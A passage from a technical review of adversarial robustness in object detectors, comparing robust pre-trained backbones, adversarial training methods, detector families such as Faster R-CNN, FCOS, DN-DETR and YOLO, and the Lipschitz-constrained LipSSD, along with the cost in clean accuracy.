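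Better pre-training improved the detectors. Two research groups had released adversarially trained versions of ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network about the size of ResNet-50. One version kept 44.4% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack and the other 48.8%. On COCO, three detectors scored 2.2 to 3.1 points higher under A_cls, and slightly higher on clean images, when they started from the more robust version. The two versions have the same structure, so the difference must come from how the groups trained them.

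Adversarial training on ImageNet usually uses two or three PGD steps, which makes it take three or four times as much compute as ordinary pre-training. Downloading a finished backbone avoids this computation, but training the detector still requires powerful hardware. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, report that training on COCO with the recipe took 34 hours for Faster R-CNN, 26 for FCOS and 32 for DN-DETR on eight NVIDIA 3090 graphics cards. Training with their own patch defense, which builds on the same recipe, took between 38 and 48 hours.

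### Why clean fine-tuning loses the benefit

Chen, Xie and colleagues seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in 2021, before they developed Det-AdvProp. They trained EfficientDet detectors from ImageNet backbones that had been pre-trained normally, with AdvProp, or with Noisy Student, which trains on noisy images and extra data. The AdvProp and Noisy Student backbones were more accurate classifiers than the normal ones. With AdvProp, for example, the larger network was 0.6 points more accurate on ImageNet, and its error on corrupted images was 6.1 points lower.

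These advantages had mostly disappeared after up to 300 epochs of detection training on COCO. Detectors with the improved backbones did about as well as those with ordinary ones, and sometimes worse, on both clean and corrupted images. Pre-training itself still helped. An EfficientDet-D3 scored 46.8 COCO AP with an ordinary pre-trained backbone, compared with 41.7 when trained from scratch.

The two results are compatible because the experiments trained and tested detectors differently. Chen, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned on clean images and measured resistance to noise, blur and similar corruption. Li, Chen and Hu used attacked images during fine-tuning and measured resistance to attacks.

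In *FROD*, Awais, Lyu and colleagues (2023) put an adversarially pre-trained backbone into RetinaNet, fine-tuned the detector on clean PASCAL VOC images with common settings, and then attacked it with ten steps of A_cls at a budget of 8. Its AP50 under attack was 0.4, compared with 0.01 for a detector with an ordinary backbone. Fine-tuning on clean images had therefore erased almost all the robustness the backbone started with.

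Awais and colleagues recovered much of the robustness with two changes that add no training time. The common settings retrain three of the backbone's four blocks and freeze its batch normalisation statistics, whereas they retrained at most one block and let the statistics adapt to the new images. The detector then scored 67.1 on clean images and 20.3 under A_cls, although its detection training included no attacked images. With the statistics frozen, the score under attack was 10.2. Robustness fell steadily as they retrained more blocks, which matches the effect of the learning rate in Li, Chen and Hu's experiments. In both cases, the detector keeps its robustness if the backbone stays close to its starting weights.

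Awais and colleagues then added a short phase of adversarial training with one-step attacks, starting at epoch 30 of 50, and a loss that keeps the backbone's features close to those of a frozen copy. These additions raised the score under A_cls to 25.2 and lowered the clean score to 64.8. They measured the computation required at 1.9 times that of ordinary training, compared with 2.8 times for a fast version of MTD and 13.5 times for CWAT. Robustness was lower when the adversarial phase started before epoch 30 or after epoch 35.

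In this phase, attacking only the classification loss worked better than attacking box regression (21.6) or both losses (21.2). Awais and colleagues suggest that this is because the backbone had already learned to resist classification attacks. But the test also used the classification attack (A_cls), which favours a detector trained on it.

Their scores need some caution because they don't state the step size of their PGD attack, and a finer attack might do more damage. Their main table also presents MTD and CWAT as results for RetinaNet, but the numbers are those Chen, Kung and Chen published for SSD, so it doesn't show that the new method beats the older ones on the same detector. Neither problem casts doubt on the collapse to 0.4, because a stronger attack could only lower the score further.

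Other research also suggests that robustness is often lost in ordinary fine-tuning. In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Yamada and Otani (2022) studied convolutional networks trained on ImageNet to resist image corruption. As detection backbones, these networks passed on less robustness than an ordinary Swin Transformer, which has a different design and had no such training. When Yamada and Otani fully fine-tuned the robust classifiers on CIFAR-10, the robustness disappeared.

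A robust backbone may be useful even to someone who cares only about clean accuracy. Salman and colleagues initialized Faster R-CNN with robust and ordinary versions of ResNet-50, then fine-tuned it on clean images. The best robust version gave a higher AP than the ordinary one on both PASCAL VOC and COCO. On PASCAL VOC, though, they compared the best of twelve robust backbones with a single ordinary one, so part of that gain may come from chance. They do not report testing these detectors against attacks.

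### The error amplification argument

Li, Chen and Hu explain the importance of the backbone by the way errors grow inside a network. A small change to the image causes a change in the first layer's output, which causes a change in the second layer's output, and so on. If layer $i$ can enlarge a change by a factor of at most $K_i$, the change after $n$ layers satisfies

$$\lVert \Delta_n \rVert \le K_1 K_2 \cdots K_n \lVert \delta \rVert.$$

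If each of ten layers can enlarge a change by a factor of 1.5, the change could grow up to 58-fold. Li, Chen and Hu argue that a robust backbone stops this growth early, while a robust head alone receives features that the attack has already badly corrupted.

The formula alone doesn't support this. Reducing the first five factors to 1 lowers the limit to 7.6, but so does reducing the last five, because the order of the factors doesn't affect their product. The argument must also assume that later layers can't repair the damage once it's large. This is plausible, because if an attack makes a dog's features identical to a cat's, the head can't tell them apart.

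Li, Chen and Hu tested the idea on a ResNet-50 classifier for 100 ImageNet classes. They divided the network into a shallow part and a deep part with about the same number of weights. They then adversarially trained one part and froze the other. Under 20-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 4, the network with the robust shallow part had 38.6% accuracy and the one with the robust deep part had 9.9%. The first was also more accurate on clean images, with 80.6% compared with 76.2%.

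That is a large difference, but the two parts had very different numbers of layers. ResNet-50's last few layers are very wide and hold more than half of its weights, so splitting the weights equally puts at least 40 of the 49 convolution layers on the main path into the shallow part. The experiment shows that making most of the layers robust works better than making the last few robust, but not that early layers matter more than an equal number of later ones. It also tested a classifier, so it doesn't show how much a detector's head contributes.

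### Which robust backbones are available

Published experiments on detectors use only a few robust backbones. Salman and colleagues released robust models including ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two wider versions of ResNet-50. Researchers have since used the ResNet-50 from that release, and two robust versions of ConvNeXt-T, as backbones for Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR.

YOLO detectors are the main gap in the available adversarially pre-trained weights. They use custom backbones instead of standard ImageNet networks, and Li, Zhu and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that they had left YOLO out of their experiments because nobody had released such weights for it. In August 2026, Wu and colleagues still built AdROD, their defense for driving, on a small YOLO and a Faster R-CNN with ordinary COCO weights. AdROD doesn't need a robust backbone, and its training took about ten hours on one graphics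 card.

It may be possible to make an existing backbone robust without training it again from the beginning. *Mind the Detail* (2025) does this for ViTDet, a detector whose backbone is a vision transformer. The method keeps a frozen copy $g_0$ of the original backbone and trains a new version $g$ so that its features for an attacked image match the original features for the clean one:

$$\min_g \sum_i \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le r} \lVert g(x_i + \delta) - g_0(x_i) \rVert_2^2.$$

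The training needs no labels and ran for 20,000 steps with 16 ImageNet images each, about a quarter of one pass through the dataset. In principle, the same method could produce a robust backbone for YOLO. However, *Mind the Detail* uses the detector to find clinically relevant details in magnetic resonance images, not to defend against attacks. A robust backbone gives more meaningful gradients for this task.

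## Choosing between two-stage, single-stage and transformer detectors

Adversarially pre-trained backbones work with all three main families of detector, so researchers can train each family in the same way and compare the results. Li, Chen and Hu did this with Faster R-CNN (two-stage), FCOS (single-stage) and DN-DETR (transformer). Under the strongest attack on each, the three detectors scored within 3.4 points of one another, while switching to a better backbone added 3.5 to 6.9 points. A developer can therefore choose a detector mainly for its speed and clean accuracy, and focus on the backbone to improve robustness.

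### Three detectors with the same training

Li, Chen and Hu trained all three detectors on COCO for 24 epochs, using a ResNet-50 backbone and the recipe from the previous section. For comparison, they also trained each one from an ordinary ImageNet backbone. The attacks ran for 20 steps at a budget of 4, and the scores are AP50. CWA is again the class-wise attack on both losses.

| Detector | Backbone | Clean | A_cls | A_reg | CWA |
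|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | 41.2 | 18.6 | 33.7 | 22.1 |
| FCOS | Ordinary | 35.6 | 17.7 | 33.9 | 16.6 |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 44.8 | 18.4 | 43.6 | 17.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | Robust | 49.3 | 25.5 | 40.5 | 29.3 |
| FCOS | Robust | 46.6 | 25.2 | 44.4 | 24.0 |
| DN-DETR | Robust | 49.1 | 27.7 | 43.8 | 27.4 |

Under A_cls, the best and worst detectors differ by 0.9 points with ordinary backbones and 2.5 points with robust ones. Switching to a robust backbone adds 6.9 to 9.3 points under A_cls, but only 0.2 points for DN-DETR under A_reg.

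The strongest attack differs between detectors. A_cls does the most damage to Faster R-CNN, while CWA does slightly more to FCOS and DN-DETR. A comparison under CWA alone would put Faster R-CNN 5.3 points ahead of FCOS, although their lowest scores across the attacks differ by only 1.5. Adding the box-regression loss probably diverts the attack on Faster R-CNN from the class scores. It changes little in FCOS, which fits Dunnett and colleagues' finding that classification dominates an attack on FCOS's total loss.

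YOLOv4 needs another attack, one that targets objectness, which Choi and Tian found to be its main weakness. Anyone who tested it only with A_cls and A_reg would wrongly conclude that it is far more robust than the three detectors above.

AP50 also hides a large difference in box quality. At an IoU threshold of 0.75, A_reg lowers average precision from 31.6 to 17.0 for Faster R-CNN, from 33.4 to 25.0 for DN-DETR, and from 32.4 to 28.0 for FCOS. The order is the same with a different backbone, so it is probably not an accident of one training run. Part of the gap may come from the attack, because A_reg maximises the detector's own box-regression loss, which differs across the three. Still, FCOS looks like the safest of the three for an application that needs tight boxes.

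### How far the comparison reaches

The comparison uses one detector from each family, and all three perform about equally well without any defense, with clean AP50 between 60.9 and 62.2. A weaker detector from any of these families might well be less robust. DN-DETR used features at a single scale, whereas many newer transformer detectors combine several scales.

Training all three detectors with the same recipe makes the comparison fair in one sense, but the recipe may not suit them equally. Li, Chen and Hu chose the AdamW optimiser partly because detectors like DETR tend to use it. Tuning the settings separately for Faster R-CNN and FCOS could close a gap of two or three points.

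DN-DETR's small lead may also be partly due to a weaker attack, because the matching of predictions to true objects can change between attack steps. Li, Chen and Hu do not mention correcting for this. DETR-type detectors also compute losses at intermediate layers during training, and *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* describes an attack that uses these losses. Running that attack on an adversarially trained DN-DETR would be a useful check. The same paper found that the attention mechanism gives undefended detectors no extra protection.

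The detectors nearly tie only when the attack makes small changes across the whole image. When Li, Zhu and colleagues tested the same kind of training against clothing printed with adversarial textures, Faster R-CNN and FCOS kept an AP50 of about 30, while DN-DETR fell to 0.0.

### What a better backbone adds

Li, Chen and Hu then replaced ResNet-50 with the two adversarially trained versions of ConvNeXt-T described in the previous section. The first row of the table gives each backbone's accuracy as an ImageNet classifier under AutoAttack, and the other rows give the detectors' AP50 under A_cls.

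| | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-T, less robust version | ConvNeXt-T, more robust version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier | 36.4 | 44.4 | 48.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 25.5 | 29.8 | 32.4 |
| FCOS | 25.2 | 29.5 | 31.7 |
| DN-DETR | 27.7 | 28.9 | 32.0 |

Each detector improves as its backbone becomes a more robust classifier. Faster R-CNN and FCOS gain roughly half a point on COCO for every extra point their backbone scores on ImageNet, while DN-DETR gains about a third of a point.

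The ranking of the detectors depends on the backbone. DN-DETR leads with ResNet-50 but comes last with the less robust ConvNeXt-T. With the more robust ConvNeXt-T, all three are within 0.7 points under A_cls, and Faster R-CNN has the highest score under its strongest attack. These changes in ranking are another reason to give little weight to DN-DETR's lead in the first table.

How much of the gain comes from ConvNeXt-T's design is less clear, because the backbones also differ in their training. Training alone can make a difference of two or three points, as it did between the two versions of ConvNeXt-T. The design probably helps, since even the less robust version beat ResNet-50 on all three detectors, although it was pre-trained with two attack steps per update and ResNet-50 with three. But training ResNet-50 with a recent method might close part of the gap, and Li, Chen and Hu did not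 test this.

### Moving computation from the head to the backbone

If the backbone matters more than the head for robustness, moving computation from the head to the backbone should make a detector more robust at the same speed. To test this, Li, Chen and Hu increased the third stage of ConvNeXt-T from 9 blocks to 12 and adversarially pre-trained the deeper network on ImageNet. They then shrank each detector's head to offset the added computation.

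| Detector | Change to the head | A_cls | CWA | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 256 to 192 channels | 32.4 to 33.3 | 35.9 to 37.1 | 25.4 to 25.6 |
| FCOS | 256 to 192 channels | 31.7 to 33.3 | 30.4 to 31.9 | 24.5 to 25.3 |
| DN-DETR | 6 to 3 encoder layers | 32.0 to 32.8 | 30.9 to 31.7 | 20.0 to 20.1 |

In Faster R-CNN, the backbone's computation rose from 91 to 105 billion operations per image while the head's fell from 118 to 64 billion. The detector became slightly faster and slightly more robust.

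The improvement is consistent but small, at 0.8 to 1.6 points under A_cls, and the paper reports no repeated runs. Clean AP50 also rose by about a point, so the new versions may simply be better detectors overall. Testing the deeper backbone with the original head would have shown whether the smaller head reduces robustness. A gain of this size hardly justifies a new round of adversarial pre-training on ImageNet for someone who would otherwise download a finished backbone.

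### Attacks that carry over to another detector

An attacker who can't see a detector's weights can compute an attack on a substitute detector and try it on the target. Li, Chen and Hu tested this with six adversarially trained detectors, pairing each of the three designs with ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T. These are the results for DN-DETR with ResNet-50, which scored 49.1 on clean images.

| Detector used to compute the attack | AP50 of DN-DETR with ResNet-50 |
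|---|---|
| The same detector | 27.7 |
| Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 | 33.9 |
| FCOS with ResNet-50 | 34.0 |
| Faster R-CNN with ConvNeXt-T | 35.8 |
| FCOS with ConvNeXt-T | 35.9 |
| DN-DETR with ConvNeXt-T | 35.3 |

Attacks generated on a detector with the target's backbone but a different design did more damage than attacks generated on one with the target's design but a different backbone. The same was true for the other targets, which agrees with other evidence that much of a detector's weakness lies in its backbone. The backbone's size doesn't explain this, because DN-DETR's backbone and head have similar numbers of parameters (23 and 20 million).

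But the difference here is under two points, and every substitute cut at least 13 points from the clean score, so keeping the backbone secret or picking an unusual one would protect this detector only a little. Zhang and Wang also found in 2019 that attacks transfer to some extent between detectors with different backbones and designs, although their MTD-trained SSD withstood them well.

A defense that combines several detectors is weaker if attacks transfer between them, since one attack may then fool them all. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* finds that attacks transfer easily between undefended variants of DETR, and suggests combining more diverse models. According to Li, Chen and Hu, earlier work on combined detectors mostly varied the heads, but their results suggest varying the backbones first.

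### Single-stage detectors in 2019

The oldest comparison of designs comes from Zhang and Wang, who applied MTD to four single-stage detectors. Two of these, RFB and FSSD, extend SSD. RFB adds blocks that let each feature draw on a wider region of the image, and FSSD merges features from several layers. In the main comparison the backbone changes along with the detector, but other results in the paper allow a comparison with matched backbones. All scores are AP50 at a budget of 8.

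| Backbone | Detector | PASCAL VOC, DAG | PASCAL VOC, RAP | COCO, RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | SSD | 22.9 | 39.1 | 16.4 |
| ResNet-50 | RFB | 27.4 | 48.7 | 21.6 |
| DarkNet-53 | SSD | 26.2 | 46.6 | 18.8 |
| DarkNet-53 | FSSD | 29.4 | 46.8 | 20.9 |
| DarkNet-53 | YOLOv3 | 27.6 | 44.3 | 21.5 |

The three designs score similarly with DarkNet-53. With ResNet-50, RFB beats SSD by 4.5 to 9.6 points, a larger gap than any between the three modern detectors under A_cls. RFB also beats SSD by 6.7 points on clean COCO images, which may account for much of its lead under attack.

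These results are mainly of historical interest. Zhang and Wang trained every detector from scratch, without a robust backbone, and YOLOv3 received larger images than the others. RAP was also a mild test for detectors trained this way, lowering YOLOv3's score on COCO only from 24.0 to 21.5.

### YOLO and newer transformer detectors

The modern comparison does not include YOLO. Li, Zhu and colleagues expect that their patch defense would work on YOLO if someone trained a robust backbone for it. Until such a backbone exists, a YOLO detector has to learn robustness from detection data alone.

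Several groups have nevertheless trained YOLO adversarially, mostly against narrower threats. *Can't Slow Me Down* covers three versions of YOLO and tests them against three latency attacks. The table gives AP50 on COCO, and each score under attack is the lowest across the three attacks.

| Detector | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
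|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-tiny | 36.5 | 0.2 | 25.8 | 18.7 |
| YOLOv5s | 51.3 | 7.9 | 43.6 | 33.4 |
| YOLOv8s | 57.7 | 10.9 | 45.7 | 42.0 |

After adversarial training, YOLOv8s keeps 92% of its clean score under a latency attack and YOLOv3-tiny keeps 72%. The newer design may not be the reason for this gap, because the two models also differ in size. These scores don't show that YOLOv8s is more robust than Faster R-CNN, because the training used a budget of only 1 and a latency attack tries to create false boxes, whereas A_cls can also hide or mislabel the real objects.

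Other YOLO experiments use adversarial patches. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) describes repeated rounds of attack and adversarial training on YOLOv10, and concludes that adversarial training alone does not protect it well enough. Wu and colleagues compared AdROD with a baseline of adversarial training against patches on a chosen class of object.

DN-DETR's result is weak evidence about other transformer detectors. Deformable DETR applies attention to a few selected points on several feature grids, and RT-DETR changes the architecture to run in real time. Open-vocabulary detectors also take class names as text, so their class scores depend on a second network. Li, Chen and Hu tested none of these designs. The backbone result gives some reason to expect similar robustness from a detector with a standard backbone, but someone would have to test that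 with attacks suited to the detector.

### LipSSD: limiting how fast the output can change

Choosing among existing detectors changes robustness only modestly. *LipSSD*, from July 2026, instead rebuilds SSD so that small changes to the image can't grow as they pass through the network. In the previous section's error amplification argument, $K_i$ is the largest factor by which layer $i$ can enlarge a change. LipSSD keeps $K_i$ at 1 for nearly every layer.

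A convolution multiplies its input by a large matrix, and its factor $K_i$ is the matrix's largest singular value, the most by which it can stretch any input. Dividing the matrix by this value would bring the factor down to 1, but it would leave the smaller singular values below 1. A signal that shrinks by half in each of ten layers keeps only a thousandth of its strength, which makes the network hard to train. LipSSD therefore pushes all the singular values towards 1. It rearranges the filter weights into a matrix $M$, scales it and repeatedly applies

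$$M_{t+1} = \tfrac{3}{2} M_t - \tfrac{1}{2} M_t M_t^\top M_t.$$

Each singular value $s$ then becomes $1.5s - 0.5s^3$. A value of 0.5 rises to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 in four rounds, while a value of 1 does not change.

The other layers need changes too. ReLU, the usual activation function, loses information by setting negative values to zero. LipSSD instead sorts the values within small groups, which keeps all of them. Most of its pooling layers take the square root of the sum of squares in each window, but one ordinary pooling layer remains and can enlarge a change in its input threefold. The layers that predict box positions have no limit on how much they can enlarge a change, because researchers don't yet know how well constrained networks can handle regression. The paper doesn't claim a guarantee for the final detections.

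The developers chose SSD because its parts are simple enough to constrain. They found the proposal stage of Faster R-CNN and the internal modules of YOLO harder to control, and they describe self-attention in transformers as an open problem.

They also tested a looser version, SLipSSD, which rescales the output of each convolution and lets changes to the input grow somewhat. The scores below are AP50 on PASCAL VOC. The budget limits the overall length of the perturbation, with pixel values on a scale of 0 to 1. A budget of 5, spread evenly over a 300 by 300 image, changes each value by about 2.5 out of 255, so these results can't be compared with those at a per-pixel budget of 8.

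| Detector | Budget | Clean | A_cls | A_reg | Attack that hides objects | Attack that swaps labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 3 | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| SLipSSD | 3 | 65.1 | 7.4 | 16.4 | 19.5 | 40.0 |
| LipSSD | 3 | 56.6 | 16.6 | 33.2 | 37.4 | 52.0 |
| SLipSSD | 5 | 65.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 7.3 | 13.6 |
| SSD with MTD | 5 | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 33.1 | 38.4 |
| SLipSSD with MTD | 5 | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 34.7 | 53.7 |

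LipSSD is much more robust than an ordinary SSD without training on attacked images, but adversarial training works better. At a budget of 5, SSD with MTD has almost the same clean score as SLipSSD and scores 14 to 26 points higher under every attack in the table. It also matches LipSSD's scores under A_cls and A_reg, although the attacks on it had a larger budget, and its clean score is 7.5 points higher. LipSSD's constraint is more useful when added to MTD, where it mainly helps against attacks that the training did not include.

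Clean accuracy falls less on specialised datasets. The developers tested on KITTI and LARD, a set of simulated views of airport runways, and built LipFCOS, a constrained version of FCOS. The budget is 1.

| Dataset | Detector | Clean | A_cls | A_reg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 27.5 |
| KITTI | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 70.4 |
| KITTI | FCOS | 78.7 | 35.1 | 36.9 |
| KITTI | LipFCOS | 74.7 | 69.0 | 70.7 |
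| LARD | SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| LARD | LipSSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 20.3 |
| LARD | FCOS | 96.5 | 16.0 | 2.2 |
| LARD | LipFCOS | 88.8 | 67.1 | 37.4 |

On KITTI, the attack budget is too small to test the detectors hard, since even the undefended ones keep a good part of their accuracy. At a budget of 3, A_reg lowers SSD to 7.0 and LipSSD to 48.9. On LARD, detector design makes a large difference, with LipFCOS 44.7 points ahead of LipSSD under A_cls. LipFCOS loses more clean accuracy, so the two may only differ in how they trade clean accuracy for robustness. The results on both datasets lack a comparison with adversarial training.

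Training LipSSD takes about twice as long as training SSD, but the finished detector runs at normal speed because its weights fit into ordinary convolution layers. More seriously, the constraint rules out existing pre-trained weights, so LipSSD can't start from the robust ImageNet backbones that helped Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR so much. According to the LipSSD paper, a constrained backbone pre-trained on ImageNet may be necessary to reach competitive clean accuracy on PASCAL VOC.

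## Budgeting for lost accuracy on clean images

LipSSD is less accurate than an ordinary SSD on clean PASCAL VOC images, and adversarial training similarly lowers clean accuracy. On COCO, a modern detector adversarially trained at a perturbation budget of 4 loses about 13 points of clean AP50 if it starts from a robust backbone and 17 to 25 from an ordinary one.

### Clean AP before and after training

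The table gives AP50 on clean COCO images. The first row comes from Zhang and Wang, the second from Chen and colleagues, and the rest from Li, Chen and Hu, who used plain adversarial training.

| Detector | Training | Budget | Before | After | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD (2019) | MTD | 8 | 39.8 | 27.8 | 12.0 | 30% |
| SSD (2021) | CWAT | 8 | 45.1 | 23.7 | 21.4 | 47% |
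| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary backbone | 4 | 62.2 | 41.2 | 21.0 | 34% |
| Faster R-CNN | Robust backbone | 4 | 62.2 | 49.3 | 12.9 | 21% |
| FCOS | Ordinary backbone | 4 | 60.9 | 35.6 | 25.3 | 42% |
| FCOS | Robust backbone | 4 | 60.9 | 46.6 | 14.3 | 23% |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary backbone | 4 | 61.9 | 44.8 | 17.1 | 28% |
| DN-DETR | Robust backbone | 4 | 61.9 | 49.1 | 12.8 | 21% |

The last six rows are comparable with one another because they share a budget, an image size and a training schedule. The SSD scores can't be compared with theirs because SSD had twice the budget and much smaller images, 300 by 300 pixels instead of 800 on the shorter side. Both SSDs also used batch normalisation, which may have lowered their clean scores, as it seemed to in *LipSSD*.

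Even the two SSD rows don't show that CWAT loses more clean accuracy than MTD. Zhang and Wang trained from scratch, while Chen and colleagues fine-tuned an SSD that already worked on clean images. Zhang and Wang reported that MTD scored 27.8 on clean COCO images. Chen and colleagues' implementation of MTD scored 19.0, or 24.2 in a faster version, so implementation alone can apparently change the result by almost 9 points.

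The table leaves out RobustDet. Dong and colleagues reported that its accuracy on clean COCO images dropped only from 42.0 to 36.7, but it failed the re-test on PASCAL VOC, so this smaller loss may not bring any robustness.

### Box quality and object size

AP50 understates the loss of accuracy on clean images. With a robust backbone, Faster R-CNN falls from 40.5 to 29.9 in COCO AP, a loss of 26%, compared with 21% in AP50. At an IoU threshold of 0.75, it loses 28%. COCO AP falls from 41.9 to 30.5 for FCOS and from 41.4 to 31.8 for DN-DETR, and both also lose a larger share at 0.75 than at 0.5. Some boxes that still count as correct at 0.5 therefore fit their objects less closely than before.

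The next table splits COCO AP by object size. In COCO, small objects cover less than 32 by 32 pixels and large objects cover more than 96 by 96. The adversarially trained detectors are the ones with robust backbones.

| Detector | Object size | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, A_cls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Small | 24.3 | 15.0 | 5.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | Medium | 44.1 | 32.4 | 14.9 |
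| Faster R-CNN | Large | 52.6 | 40.7 | 22.2 |
| FCOS | Small | 26.4 | 16.4 | 6.4 |
| FCOS | Medium | 45.5 | 33.2 | 16.0 |
| FCOS | Large | 54.4 | 40.8 | 22.4 |
| DN-DETR | Small | 19.4 | 12.5 | 5.3 |
| DN-DETR | Medium | 45.6 | 34.1 | 17.7 |
| DN-DETR | Large | 62.0 | 49.6 | 26.7 |

Adversarial training causes a relative drop in AP on clean images of 36 to 38% for small objects and 20 to 25% for large ones. Small objects lose fewer AP points (7 to 10, compared with 12 to 14 for large objects) because the detectors' AP on them was already low. Under A_cls, little of the small-object AP remains.

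Li, Chen and Hu conclude that robustness at each object size follows clean accuracy at that size. Lower clean accuracy only partly explains the poor robustness on small objects, because A_cls also removes a larger share of the clean AP on small objects than on large ones. They suspect that designs meant to help with small objects, such as combining several feature grids, stop working under attack. DN-DETR is consistent with this idea. It uses a single grid and keeps 42% of its clean AP on small objects, compared with 37% for Faster R-CNN and 39% for FCOS, although its clean AP on them is lower than theirs. This is weak evidence, and nobody seems to have tested the idea directly.

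The more robust ConvNeXt-T backbone raises clean AP on small objects from 15.0 to 19.3 for Faster R-CNN and from 16.4 to 20.1 for FCOS, but only from 12.5 to 13.4 for DN-DETR. Under A_cls, all three still score below 9. Anyone who needs to detect distant pedestrians should set the minimum on the small-object score, because overall AP doesn't show this weakness.

### Missed objects and false boxes

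Li, Chen and Hu used COCO's error analysis tool to find out which errors detectors make under attack. The tool starts from AP at an IoU threshold of 0.75, then stops counting one kind of error at a time, in this order: loose boxes, badly placed boxes, confusion with similar classes, confusion with other classes, and boxes on background. The rise in AP at each step measures the effect of that error. Any remaining gap to 100 comes from missed objects.

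On clean images, relaxing the threshold from 0.75 to 0.5 raises Faster R-CNN's AP from 31.6 to 49.3, which leaves 50.7 points of other errors. Under A_cls, the same change raises AP from 15.1 to 25.5 and leaves 74.5. The attack therefore adds 23.8 points of error beyond loose boxes. As with the other two detectors, most of this added error is missed objects and background mistaken for objects. Li, Chen and Hu propose designing detector parts that better separate objects from background, but do not build any.

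The analysis doesn't show which errors adversarial training itself adds on clean images. One likely change is lower confidence scores. Dong and colleagues found that, among boxes scoring above 0.3 on clean images, an MTD-trained SSD typically gave a confidence of about 0.7, while RobustDet, whose clean accuracy is nearly normal, gave about 0.95. If every score fell by the same amount, AP would not change, because it depends only on the ranking of the boxes, but a deployed system with a fixed threshold would miss more objects. Its developer should therefore choose the threshold again after adversarial training.

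### Working from a minimum clean AP

Suppose a Faster R-CNN must keep a clean AP50 of at least 52 on COCO. These are the published results at a budget of 4, all from Li, Chen and Hu.

| Backbone | Clean AP50 | AP50 under A_cls | Meets the minimum of 52? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 18.6 | no |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 49.3 | 25.5 | no |
| ConvNeXt-T, less robust version | 52.9 | 29.8 | yes |
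| ConvNeXt-T, more robust version | 55.4 | 32.4 | yes |
| Deeper ConvNeXt-T, smaller head | 56.5 | 33.3 | yes |

The backbone is the first thing to change, because clean and robust AP rise together. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-T detector scores 55.4 on clean images, 6.8 points below the ordinary detector's 62.2, but the ordinary detector uses ResNet-50. An ordinary ConvNeXt-T detector would probably score higher, so the loss from adversarial training with that backbone is probably more than 6.8 points. Li, Chen and Hu give no result for an ordinary ConvNeXt-T detector, so the exact loss is unknown.

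If the minimum is 58, none of these detectors meets it. One remaining option is to lower the replay parameter $m$, the number of times free adversarial training uses each batch in a row. In the only published comparison, on PASCAL VOC at a budget of 8, $m=2$ lost 4.7 clean points and gained 25.6 under A_cls compared with ordinary training. Raising $m$ from 2 to 4 lost more than a further 4.7 clean points for only a quarter of that gain, so the early gains in robustness sacrifice much less clean accuracy per point than the later ones.

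On PASCAL VOC, $m=2$ lost 44% as much clean accuracy as $m=4$. If the same proportion held on COCO, the detector with the robust ResNet-50 would score about 56.5 on clean images instead of 49.3. This estimate is a guess that extrapolates across two datasets and two budgets, and a score of 56.5 would still miss a minimum of 58. Using $m=2$ with ConvNeXt-T might reach 58, but that combination is also untested.

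The other option is a smaller training budget, for which there is even less evidence. No COCO experiment trains one detector at several budgets and then attacks each version with small steps. Results at a budget of 1 are mixed. Det-AdvProp slightly raised the clean AP of larger detectors, while a YOLOv8s trained against latency attacks lost 12 points of clean AP50. These experiments differ in much more than the budget, so a developer would have to train at budgets of, say, 1, 2 and 4 and test every version at the budget expected from a real attacker.

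Adding clean and robust AP together is a poor way to choose the final model because the sum hides the trade-off between them. On PASCAL VOC, the sum is nearly the same for $m=2$ (101.4) and $m=4$ (101.9). A better method comes from visual place recognition, which finds where a photograph was taken by matching it to known images. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) sets a limit on the drop in clean performance and reports the best robust score among the saved epochs that stay within it.

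With the loss of clean accuracy limited to 5 points, the method proposed there reached robust scores of 47.3 and 55.3 on two models. Plain adversarial training had no saved epoch within the limit. It had already lost 9.5 and 6.9 clean points after three epochs, which left only the original model, with a robust score of zero. It eventually overtook the new method in robustness, after losing 13 to 14 clean points. Detector papers mostly report one finished model per method, which makes this kind of comparison impossible.

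### When the price is worth paying

By a rough calculation, adversarial training improves Faster R-CNN's average accuracy only if an attacker alters more than about a third of the images. If the altered share is $p$ and we treat AP as an average over images, the ordinary Faster R-CNN scores $62.2(1-p) + 0.1p$ and the one with the robust ResNet-50 scores $49.3(1-p) + 25.5p$. The two are equal at $p \approx 0.34$. Few systems will face that many attacks, so the usual reason to accept the lower accuracy on clean images is that a failure under attack would be very harmful, for example in a car or a security camera.

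The loss on COCO may also be a poor guide to the loss in a particular application. Li, Zhu and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN detectors trained on COCO only on detecting people. On the clean images of Inria, a set of photographs of people, the ordinary detector scored 96.2 and the one trained with Li, Chen and Hu's recipe scored 95.9. On scenes with a computer-generated person, the ordinary detector scored 86.4 and the robust one 92.5. The second test has only 130 images, so the gain may not mean much, but the loss was nowhere near COCO's 12.9 points in either test. Starting weights still made a difference, as a detector trained with MTD from an ordinary backbone scored 92.3 on Inria.

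### Why the loss is so large

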